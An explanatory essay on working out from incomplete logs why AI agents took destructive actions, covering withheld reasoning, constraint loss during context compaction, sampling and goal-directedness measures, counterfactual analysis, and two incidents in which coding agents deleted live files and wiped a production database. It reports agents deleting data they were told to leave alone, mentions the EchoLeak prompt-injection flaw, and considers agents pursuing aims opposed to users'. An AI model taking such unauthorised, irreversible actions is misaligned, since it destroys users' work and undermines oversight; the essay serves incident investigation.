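# Inferring why an AI agent took a destructive action from incomplete logs

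## What an agent's log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can issue commands to a computer and read the results. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, manage servers, sort email and carry out research. Agents have also deleted databases, wiped files and damaged machines that nobody asked them to touch. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left it unusable.

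Investigators want to know why an agent took a destructive action because the remedy depends on the reason. Clearer labels might prevent a repeat if the agent mistook a live database for a test copy, but they wouldn't help if it had every sign that the database was live and went ahead anyway. The main evidence is the agent's transcript, which records the inputs, commands, results and any saved reasoning from one run (one execution of a task from start to finish). Logs, the files in which software stores transcripts, are rarely complete, and several of the usual gaps are in the parts where a reader would look for the agent's reason.

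### How an agent runs

An agent consists of a model, which takes in and produces text, and a scaffold, which is the software around the model. The scaffold supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and carries out its commands.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The scaffold first assembles the model's input from a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or the firm that deploys the agent), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request, in that order. The input up to any given point is called the prefix. The model reads the prefix and writes some reasoning, its chain of thought, followed by a command, perhaps one that lists the largest folders. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the prefix and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on steps, time or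 cost. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents finish in a handful of calls and others go on for thousands of steps.

The model carries nothing from one call to the next except what the scaffold or the developer's servers put back into the prefix. When the agent ran a command, the only information available to it was therefore the prefix of that call and whatever training had built into the model. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing the exact prefix can be difficult because part of it comes from the task, part from the scaffold and part from the company that serves the model.

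Code around the model can change its behaviour too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, many users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the raw model and ran it independently. Anyone who saw only the final output would have blamed the model for refusals that the surrounding system caused.

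### How the model picks each word

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every possible next token i it computes a score, z_i, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

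In a simplified example, a model chooses between "keep", "ask" and "delete", which have scores of 4, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, so the model picks "keep" about 72% of the time, "ask" about 27% and "delete" about 1.3%, or about one draw in 76. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles each score before the exponential is taken. This widens the gaps and changes the percentages to about 88%, 12% and 0.03%, so the model picks "delete" in roughly one draw in 3,400.

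Many systems also discard the least likely tokens. With the top_p setting, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a given total. If top_p is 0.99, "delete" stays in at the higher temperature, because "keep" and "ask" together reach only 98.7%. At the lower temperature those two reach 99.97%, so the software discards "delete" and the agent can't choose it. Real actions take many tokens and usually follow reasoning that is itself sampled word by word, so nobody can work out the odds of a real command this simply.

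A transcript normally shows only the tokens the model produced, without their probabilities or the alternatives. The word "delete" therefore looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 1.3% or 99%.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, no longer lets users change sampling settings such as temperature and top_p. *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, lists fourteen models that reject any temperature but the default, with top_p at 0.99, and since an October 2026 version the interface has rejected the settings on every model. This removes one unknown when reading logs from those models, but it also prevents an outsider from lowering the temperature to find out what the model was most likely to do.

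### What a full record would hold

Most of the items below come from a longer list that Ezell and colleagues made for incident investigators. Their list does not include activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, but they do want investigators to have access to the model itself in serious cases.

| Record | What it bears on | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The prefix at each step, with system prompt and any summaries | What the agent had in front of it | Split between user, scaffold vendor and model developer |
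| Commands and their results | What the agent did | User; scaffold vendor; developer for a limited time |
| Raw chain of thought | What the model wrote before it acted | Model developer, or whoever runs an open model |
| Subagents' transcripts | What helper agents received and did | User or scaffold vendor |
| Sampling settings and random seed | How likely the alternatives were | Whoever serves the model; sometimes the user |
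| Exact model version | Which model to test afterwards | Model developer; user, if the log has a dated name |
| State of the outside system before and after | Whether the target was what the agent took it for | User or tool vendor |
| Activations | What computation preceded the action | Whoever runs the model, if anyone stored them |

### Reasoning that nobody outside can read

The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for an agent's reasons, but the largest developers withhold it. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw text. Users can get a summary written by a different model. On newer models the summary is also off by default, and the response contains an empty text field and a signature, a long string of characters that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is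 not authentic*, describes opening the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text.

OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning either, and provides a summary only to users who request one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement, with an encrypted signature and a summary that users have to turn on. Anthropic says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or model family, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation (training one model on another's output).

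Anthropic says its summaries of a model's reasoning preserve the key ideas. The summaries are probably good enough for a programmer debugging code. They are weaker evidence about a motive, because the interpretation can depend on whether the model wrote that a folder "is" a backup or "might be" one, and nobody outside the company can check the summary against the original. Several newer Claude models also write short progress updates between commands for the person watching. When a user has turned summaries on, these updates come back in the same form as the reasoning summaries, so a reader cannot tell which remarks were meant for an audience.

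All this applies to models that people use through a company's servers, not to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the open-weight gpt-oss models give the raw chain of thought to whoever runs them, partly to support safety research, and advises against showing it to end users.

Reasoning can also drop out of the agent's own input. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's finished reply, including all the commands in between. Older Claude models keep reasoning only for the current turn; when the user sends another message, Anthropic's servers remove the earlier reasoning from the input. Newer Claude models keep it, and OpenAI made a similar change to its default with GPT-5.6. Some switches between models also discard reasoning. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude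 Fable 5.1, so switching from Fable to Opus removes it. If an older Claude model writes a sensible warning in its reasoning at turn three and deletes something at turn nine, the warning is no longer in its input when it makes the deletion. An investigator who sees both in the log may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored its own warning.

### Instructions that disappear during a run

The user's instructions can also be lost. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a long run nears that limit, most scaffolds use compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far, the scaffold discards the old text, and the run continues from the summary.

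Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what these summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the user's first message. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, the summaries dropped instructions on how to work, or on what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This is probably because an agent can reread its own files to see what it is building, while a prohibition often appears only in the part of the conversation being summarized.

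In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) linked the loss of an instruction during compaction to actual deletions. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest messages to delete, but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to carry on, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted email in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the constraint and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so its loss cannot explain all the deletions. In the session they use as an illustration, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

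It is hard to say how common this is in commercial products. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries retained 17% of such constraints on average, but most of the summarising models were small and open-weight. The only proprietary model retained between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. The frontier models that Salle and colleagues tested lost far fewer rules at the first compaction, though on a different task.

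A model can also miss a rule that is still in its context, because models make poor use of material in the middle of long inputs. *Governance Decay* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from compaction, where a rule is lost when the context is summarized. It also describes an attack in which someone plants text that causes the summary to omit a legitimate rule. An investigator needs the summary to tell these cases apart. If the log contains the user's original "do not delete" and the agent's later deletion, but no summary in between, the agent will appear to have simply disobeyed.

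### Subagents, versions, outside systems and activations

Some scaffolds let an agent delegate parts of a job to subagents, each with its own context. The main transcript may then contain only the agent's request and the subagent's report, while the destructive command is recorded in another file or not at all.

The model name in a log may not identify which version ran. OpenAI offers "gpt-4o", for example, both under that undated name and as two dated snapshots. It also retires old models on announced dates, so the version an investigator wants to query may no longer be available. This can matter because versions can behave differently. Ezell and colleagues recall an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering without changing its name.

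The transcript also leaves out the state of whatever the agent acted on, unless the agent happened to check it. For example, it may not show whether a folder was a link to another disk, whether a database had live connections, or whether the login the agent used belonged to a test account. A destructive action often removes the thing one would have to inspect to find out. Backups and the audit logs of a database or cloud service, where they exist, can provide the missing information.

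Activations are recorded least often. The closest thing a commercial service stores is a cache of intermediate results, which lets its servers avoid processing the same prefix twice. OpenAI keeps that cache encrypted on its own machines for at most 24 hours. Anyone with the model's weights and the exact prefix can recompute the activations, but for a closed model only the developer can try.

### Who can investigate

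The remaining records are not kept for long. By default OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for the same period. Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow its use in training. Both companies offer some customers zero data retention, under which they never store most of this content.

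Claude Code writes a plain-text transcript to the user's disk. Anthropic notes that the transcript contains anything that passes through a tool and can also include the system prompt, tool definitions and request parameters, which makes it a better record than many. Claude Code deletes it after 30 days unless the user changes the setting, and users can turn transcripts off. The file is normally stored in the user's home directory, so an agent that wipes that directory also deletes its own transcript.

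The user, perhaps with help from the database or cloud vendor, can establish what the agent did and what it acted on. Only the developer can decrypt the reasoning, confirm the model version and rerun a closed model while inspecting its internals. Users who kept their Claude logs have the encrypted reasoning, and Anthropic could in principle decrypt it even after its own copies have expired. But a developer may not be willing to help. Ezell and colleagues, who want companies to retain much more than they do, note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

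### Four explanations for the same log entry

In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information which of two explanations was correct. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's text from the user's requests, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed the instructions anyway.

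Destructive actions pose the same problem, but with more possible explanations. For example, the log of the agent that has to free up disk space might show a command that deletes a database named "orders_old", which turns out to be live.

The agent may have had a false belief about its target. It may have taken the database for a stale copy because of the database's name, or taken the production server for a test machine. "Belief" here, which need not imply anything human, means that the model behaved as if something were true, and that correct information in its context would have made the deletion less likely.

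The agent may also have misread an instruction or received conflicting ones. In that case, it had the facts about the database right and treated its removal as part of what someone had asked for. The user may have written "clear out the old orders" and meant something narrower, or the system prompt may have instructed the agent to finish without asking questions while the user wanted to approve each step. This explanation fits many of the inbox agent's sessions, since it followed the instructions in the summary. It also fits an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden text after mistaking it for a legitimate request. In these cases, a clearer instruction would have changed the outcome.

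A more serious diagnosis is that the agent pursued its assigned task recklessly. On this diagnosis, the agent had evidence that the database was in use and no permission to remove it, but deleted it anyway to free the space. The harm was a side effect that the agent gave little or no weight. Such an agent should become less likely to delete the database if it has a harmless way to free the space just as quickly.

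Finally, the agent may have had an aim opposed to the user's. In that case, it acted to cause the damage or to achieve something that depended on it. For example, it deleted the database to destroy the traces of an earlier mistake or to hinder the user's plans. Ezell and colleagues cite work suggesting that training can unintentionally reinforce goals such as acquiring power or resources. An accurate label or a harmless way to free the space should make little difference to such an agent, as long as the deletion still serves its aim.

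These explanations can overlap. An agent that mistakes a database for a copy may also have been careless about checking, and how much it should have checked depends partly on how we judge its instructions. Chance can also play a part in any of these explanations, because the log may come from the one run in 100 in which the agent didn't ask first.

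## Random sampling and goal-directed planning

Even if the deletion of "orders_old" came from the one run in 100 in which the agent didn't ask first, the agent may still have had an aim in deleting it. Calling the deletion random describes only how probable it was, given the prefix. That is compatible with the deletion being planned, which implies that it depended on its expected result, so the agent would have done something else if it had expected a different outcome from deleting the database.

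### Four kinds of deletion

The question of whether a step depended on its result is unclear until someone specifies the result. In the table, the result is free disk space, which is what the user wanted.

| | Agent would not have deleted if that freed no space | Agent would have deleted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable given the prefix | In one run in 100, the model's reasoning opens with the idea of dropping a database. The agent then finds the largest one, stops the job that uses it, deletes it and checks the free space. | In one run in 100, the model writes the wrong folder name in a routine command, and the folder is gone. |
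| Nearly certain given the prefix | The name "orders_old" leads the agent to take a live database for a stale copy. It deletes the database in 99 runs out of 100 to free space. | The agent ends every job with the same cleanup command, which wipes a folder whether or not the disk is full. |

In the run with the rare idea, random sampling produced the first step, and the goal of freeing space guided the steps that followed. The agent that misread the name was also trying to free space, but it didn't intend to delete live orders and wouldn't have done so if the label had been correct. A goal-directed deletion can therefore be an honest mistake, even when the agent makes it in almost every run.

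The probability of an action also changes during a run. If one run in 100 produces the idea of dropping a database, and 95% of those runs go on to do it, the chance of deletion is just under 1% at the start and 95% once the idea has appeared. A reported probability should therefore specify the prefix (the transcript up to that point) it was calculated from. It should also cover every way of deleting the database. An agent could use a database command, remove the files or write a script, so the exact command in the log may be rare even if some form of deletion was almost certain. Investigators can estimate these probabilities by running the model many times from the chosen prefix.

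The model is still part of the explanation when a step is called random, because it set the probabilities that the software sampled from. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting the database each time it does a job, it will delete about 100 databases in 10,000 runs.

### What makes behaviour goal-directed

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as the view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A goal proposed to explain a log should therefore predict the agent's next steps. An agent that wants free space should ignore tiny folders, try another way to free space when a command fails, and stop when the disk has room. An agent that wants to delete the orders should go on to delete their backups even when there is plenty of space. Anyone who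 has read the whole log can invent a goal that fits it, so a correct prediction is stronger evidence if the investigator makes it before reading the remaining steps.

Behaviour can also serve an outcome by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently.

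Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If an experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse seeking cheese will start going left, provided it has a chance to learn of the change. If someone secretly makes deletion useless and an agent keeps deleting files, we learn nothing about the agent's aims, because it had no chance to learn that deletion had stopped working.

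Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat isn't an agent by their definition, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), the training process counts as an agent, but the finished system generally does not, because it no longer adapts. A language model's weights are also fixed during a run. But if its prefix includes the information that deleting a certain database will free no space, and the model then deletes that database less often, it has adapted in the relevant sense.

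A log usually shows how an agent acted under only one set of conditions, which limits this test, but conditions sometimes change during a run. If an agent clears a cache, sees that free space hasn't changed, and then turns to a different target, that is some evidence that it was trying to free space. The evidence is weaker if the agent works through a fixed list regardless of the results.

The test also depends on what the investigator measures. If the analysis omits the real objective, Kenton and colleagues' method labels whatever leads directly to it as the objective. Suppose an agent frees space so that an upload can finish. An investigator who records the free space but not the upload will conclude that free space was the final goal. To detect the mistake, the investigator would have to check whether the agent still frees space when the upload no longer needs it.

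MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the behaviour under study, expressed as the probability of each action in each situation, and U is the proposed goal, expressed as a score for each outcome. The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at a decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The candidates π′ are hypothetical agents that pursue U with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible, hence "maximum entropy". E_π is an average over what the real system does. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

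In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal chances, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, so the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½, or about −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. By the same formula, a mouse that turns right 80% of the time scores 0 if its choice doesn't depend on where the cheese is, even though its habit is just as strong. Similarly, a high deletion rate is not by itself evidence of a goal.

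The score falls when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. Almost any deletion frees some space, so freed space is weak evidence that the agent wanted it. Far fewer courses of action involve switching off two backups before deleting a database, so that sequence is stronger evidence of a goal. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how much behaviour depends on an outcome, whether the system seeks or avoids it.

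MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small grid world. They acknowledge that nobody can compute it from observational data alone, because it requires running different behaviours in the same environment. The measure also becomes trivial if the goal can refer to the actions themselves, since "the agent wanted to issue exactly these commands" fits any log perfectly. For this reason, they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces.

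*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition. It also argues that researchers who try to locate goals inside a model have trouble defining what counts as one, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This is a good reason to distrust a single score for how goal-directed an agent is. It applies less to the narrower question of whether an agent would still have deleted a database if doing so had freed no space, because the answer is a fact about behaviour, even though the investigator chose which outcome to ask about.

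### Planning inside the model

A model's behaviour can depend on an outcome without any planning, for example when training has given it a good rule of thumb. Planning also requires the model to represent the outcome before it produces the steps. Rhyming verse is a clean test of whether a system that writes one token at a time can do this.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ends the next line with "rabbit". The researchers looked at features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these and injected a feature for "green", the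 ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems, which could mean that their tools missed some or that the model doesn't always plan.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard: the internal representation must help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models meet this standard in simple cases, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead in couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests the two parts separately by steering Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models, which have 8 to 14 billion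 parameters. But when the researchers stopped steering and kept the lead-up words already written under it, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, though the choice of examples inflates this figure. The lead-up words apparently did little to prepare for the new rhyme.

A model can also hold information about a coming word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the future rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on that information. Jacopin took four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and replaced the entire internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this result as a limit on the original finding, not a refutation,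 because these models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the tools differed from Anthropic's.

Sampling one token at a time doesn't rule out planning, at least over the length of a line of verse. If an agent's plan to delete a database spans many calls, the model must either write the plan down or work it out again from the prefix each time. A log with no written plan therefore doesn't show that the agent had none.

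Written reasoning doesn't show when the model settled on an action. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer and the model writes a justification for it. The model must have been considering that answer before it wrote the justification.

### Systematic and variable errors

Researchers can also sort failures without looking inside the model, by checking whether it fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard decomposition from statistics:

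error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when every mistake is inconsistent.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, generally with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was more incoherent but about as accurate, so the effect isn't only due to harder questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy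 questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will probably look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion is useful as a base rate. If a log comes from a long run, their results are also a reason to doubt that another run would end the same way.

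Error-incoherence is weaker evidence about whether the agent had an aim. Suppose we score a run 1 if the agent deletes the database and 0 if it doesn't, where 0 is correct. If the agent deletes in a fraction p of runs, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error, or 1 − p, so for a single yes-or-no outcome it depends only on how probable the failure was. The agent that gets the idea of dropping a database in one run in 100, and then carries it out step by step, scores 0.99, while the agent that misreads the label in 99 runs out of 100 scores 0.01.

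An agent with a stable aim can also behave inconsistently because it has several ways to pursue the aim, or because it only sometimes notices an opportunity. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they measured errors against known targets, and say that extracting hidden goals remains important. They also worry that most error would become systematic where training rewards the wrong thing. All the models they tested date from 2025, so the trends may not hold for current models.

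### General and singular causes

The experiments described so far support general causal claims, such as "this feature of the situation raises the deletion rate". *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such claims need many samples, because any one chain of thought is only one of many that the model could have written. But someone who has lost a database usually wants to know whether that feature caused the deletion in this particular run.

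In the inbox experiment of Wang and colleagues, a reminder of the user's constraint cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. This is good evidence that the reminder makes deletions less likely in general, but it doesn't establish whether the reminder would have prevented the deletions in a particular one of those 30 sessions.

If we treat the two counts as exact rates, the share of deletions the reminder would have prevented depends on how the 13 that happen despite it overlap with the 30 that happen without it. If all 13 are among the 30, the reminder would have prevented 17 of the 30, or 57%. If none are, it would have prevented all 30 but caused 13 that would not otherwise have happened. The share could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 100%. The range is wider when the effect is smaller. If the reminder had only reduced deletions from 30 to 28, the share would be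 between 7% and 100%.

This share is called the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its suspected cause. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, compare such questions to medical malpractice cases, where the patient must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's error. If we assume monotonicity, which here means that the reminder never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened, the range narrows to a single figure, 57%. The assumption seems reasonable for a reminder not to delete anything, but it cannot be confirmed from the data.

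Rerunning the session with the reminder doesn't show whether the reminder would have saved the email in the original session, because the rerun makes new random draws. If the email survives, the cause may be the reminder or the new draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention changes the system and produces new, unrelated outputs, while a counterfactual describes what a particular output would have been if the system had been different at the time.

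### Holding the random draw fixed

To answer a counterfactual question, one has to change the prefix and keep the luck the same. The Gumbel-max method does this by separating the model's scores from the random part of the draw. For each possible token i, the software draws a number u_i evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

g_i = −log(−log u_i)

It then picks the token with the largest value of log p(i) + g_i, which selects each token i with probability exactly p(i). To find the counterfactual, one recomputes the probabilities from the altered prefix and reuses the original values of g_i.

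In the earlier example, "keep", "ask" and "delete" have scores of 4, 3 and 0 at a temperature of 1. (Scores can replace log probabilities here because the two differ by the same constant for every token.) Suppose a label reading "live" would have raised the score of "keep" to 5. The table compares two runs with different random draws.

| | keep | ask | delete | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, no label | 4 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 | delete |
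| Run A, label added | 5 − 1.0 = 4.0 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 | keep |
| Run B, no label | 4 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 5.2 = 5.2 | delete |
| Run B, label added | 5 − 1.0 = 4.0 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 5.2 = 5.2 | delete |

Including the missing label would have changed the outcome in run A but not in run B, even though both logs contain the same prefix and the same word, "delete". Of the draws that produce "delete" without the label, about 55% would have produced "keep" with it.

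In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built this method into the sampling software for two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Their version saves the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory. Saving only the seed isn't enough, because if someone edits the text and restarts from the middle, the random numbers no longer line up with their original tokens.

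Ordinary logs contain no such record. Ravfogel and colleagues instead draw sets of random numbers that could have produced the logged words, then run each set through the altered model. This method requires the model's probabilities and produces a spread of answers. In the example, it would give 55% but would not show whether the log came from run A or run B.

Even the 55% rests on an assumption, since the log doesn't show that the software used the Gumbel-max method. Oberst and Sontag prove with a small example that other methods, with identical probabilities, give different counterfactuals. In terms of an agent's choices, their numbers could be these:

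| | ask | delete | archive | keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prefix | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Altered prefix | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose the software lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in the order shown, and draws a random point. The agent deleted the database, so the point fell between 0.25 and 0.5. With the altered prefix, that stretch belongs to "archive", so the agent would have archived the database. If the software puts "keep" before "archive", the same stretch belongs to "keep". Under the Gumbel-max method, the agent would have had about a 77% chance of still deleting the database and would otherwise have kept it. No experiment on the model's outputs could distinguish these three methods, because they produce the same probabilities from every prefix.

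Oberst and Sontag prefer the Gumbel-max method because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that a different outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to that of the observed outcome. That rules out "archive", which became less likely while the probability of "delete" stayed the same. This is a sensible assumption about the unseen draw, but it cannot be tested with data. A company that saved its sampling code and the state of its random number generator could compute the actual answer for a given token. That answer might still depend on the order in which the software lists its options, which is unrelated to the agent's motive.

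The method also has a problem with agents because it favours repeating the exact tokens in the log, which can mean different things in different situations. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When the agent meets a lion instead, option 2 is to face the animal, so a method that favours "2" would make a cautious agent act recklessly. They propose classifying actions by meaning, for instance as cautious or courageous, and carrying the class over to the new situation. For a destructive agent, the classes might be "destroys data" and "leaves data alone". The investigator has to choose the classes, and the result could depend on how they classify a command that moves a database to another disk.

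## What the record of commands shows by itself

Someone who has just lost a database usually has a list of commands, their output and whatever traces the damaged system kept, but rarely has the model's probabilities or the state of its random number generator. They can often establish what the agent did from these records, but it is harder to tell why, unless the command would make little sense under some of the possible explanations.

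### A safeguard in a deletion script

In September 2026 a software developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 live files. The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. In the eleventh, the agent was supposed to rebuild a test copy of the project, and it set out to delete the old copy.

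The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. These junctions pointed to the developer's working files. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that Claude Code wrote its own Python script for the cleanup, which was meant to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer. Junctions aren't symbolic links, so the script followed them and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. The losses included most of the project's local Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list 7,221 files but could no longer restore them.

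The check for symbolic links is the most informative detail here. An agent that thought it was allowed to delete the originals, or that wanted to destroy them, wouldn't have needed the check. The simplest reading is that the agent wrongly believed the script would stay inside the old copy. It could in principle have written a faulty check on purpose to make sabotage look like an accident, but this is an easy mistake to make innocently, because Python's usual test for symbolic links doesn't detect junctions, and Python had no separate test for them until 2023.

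Carelessness is harder to rule out. If the agent had first listed the files that the script would delete, the list would have been more than seven times as long as expected. How careless it was to skip this step depends on what the agent had already seen. An ordinary Windows directory listing labels junctions, so the agent had the information it needed if it had printed one earlier, but it had less reason to be suspicious if it had seen only folder names. The full transcript would show which it had seen.

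The number of files is poor evidence of determination, because the agent made one decision, to run the script, and the model made no choices during the next 103 seconds. An agent that deleted 40 folders with 40 separate commands, reading the result of each, would have done less damage but had many more chances to stop.

### Reconstructing a database wipe

System records can be enough to identify a destructive command before anyone opens the agent's transcript. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026 by Wisp, a company that sells blogging software, describes an incident discovered when returning users received new accounts. The production database was empty. Wisp's team looked in Postgres, the database system, which keeps a catalog of information about its own tables. The team also knew that it managed most of its tables with Prisma, a tool for changing a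 database's structure.

| What the team found | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| The table where Prisma records its changes was missing | Something had reset the structure, since deleting rows would leave this table in place |
| Postgres's estimate of the number of rows was −1 for every important table | The tables were new |
| The counters showed almost no deleted rows | Nobody had deleted the data row by row |
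| A group of tables that Prisma didn't manage was intact | Nobody had dropped the whole database |

These findings are stronger together than separately. For example, Postgres's TRUNCATE command, which empties a table all at once, can also leave an estimate of −1 and no count of deleted rows, but it wouldn't remove Prisma's own table. A script that dropped the same tables would also have spared the unmanaged ones, so Wisp goes too far in arguing that only a Prisma command could have done so. Still, the survival of those tables was a good reason to look for Prisma commands first.

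The team then ruled out its automated deployment system, which used only two safe Prisma commands and would have left Prisma's table in place. The cloud provider's audit logs showed no restores or maintenance at the time. The remaining possibility was a command from a developer's machine. The team searched nearly 2,000 Claude Code session files there for destructive Prisma commands and found one session from the right time. None of the search terms that Wisp lists matches the command that did the damage, so the search must have matched other text in the file. A search for known dangerous commands could easily have missed this command.

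The agent had run a Prisma command to compare the database structure the project expected with that of the production database. For this comparison, Prisma uses a "shadow database", a scratch database that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database as well, so Prisma wiped production. According to the transcript, the command ran at 14:32:39, and the first new user account is dated 72 seconds later.

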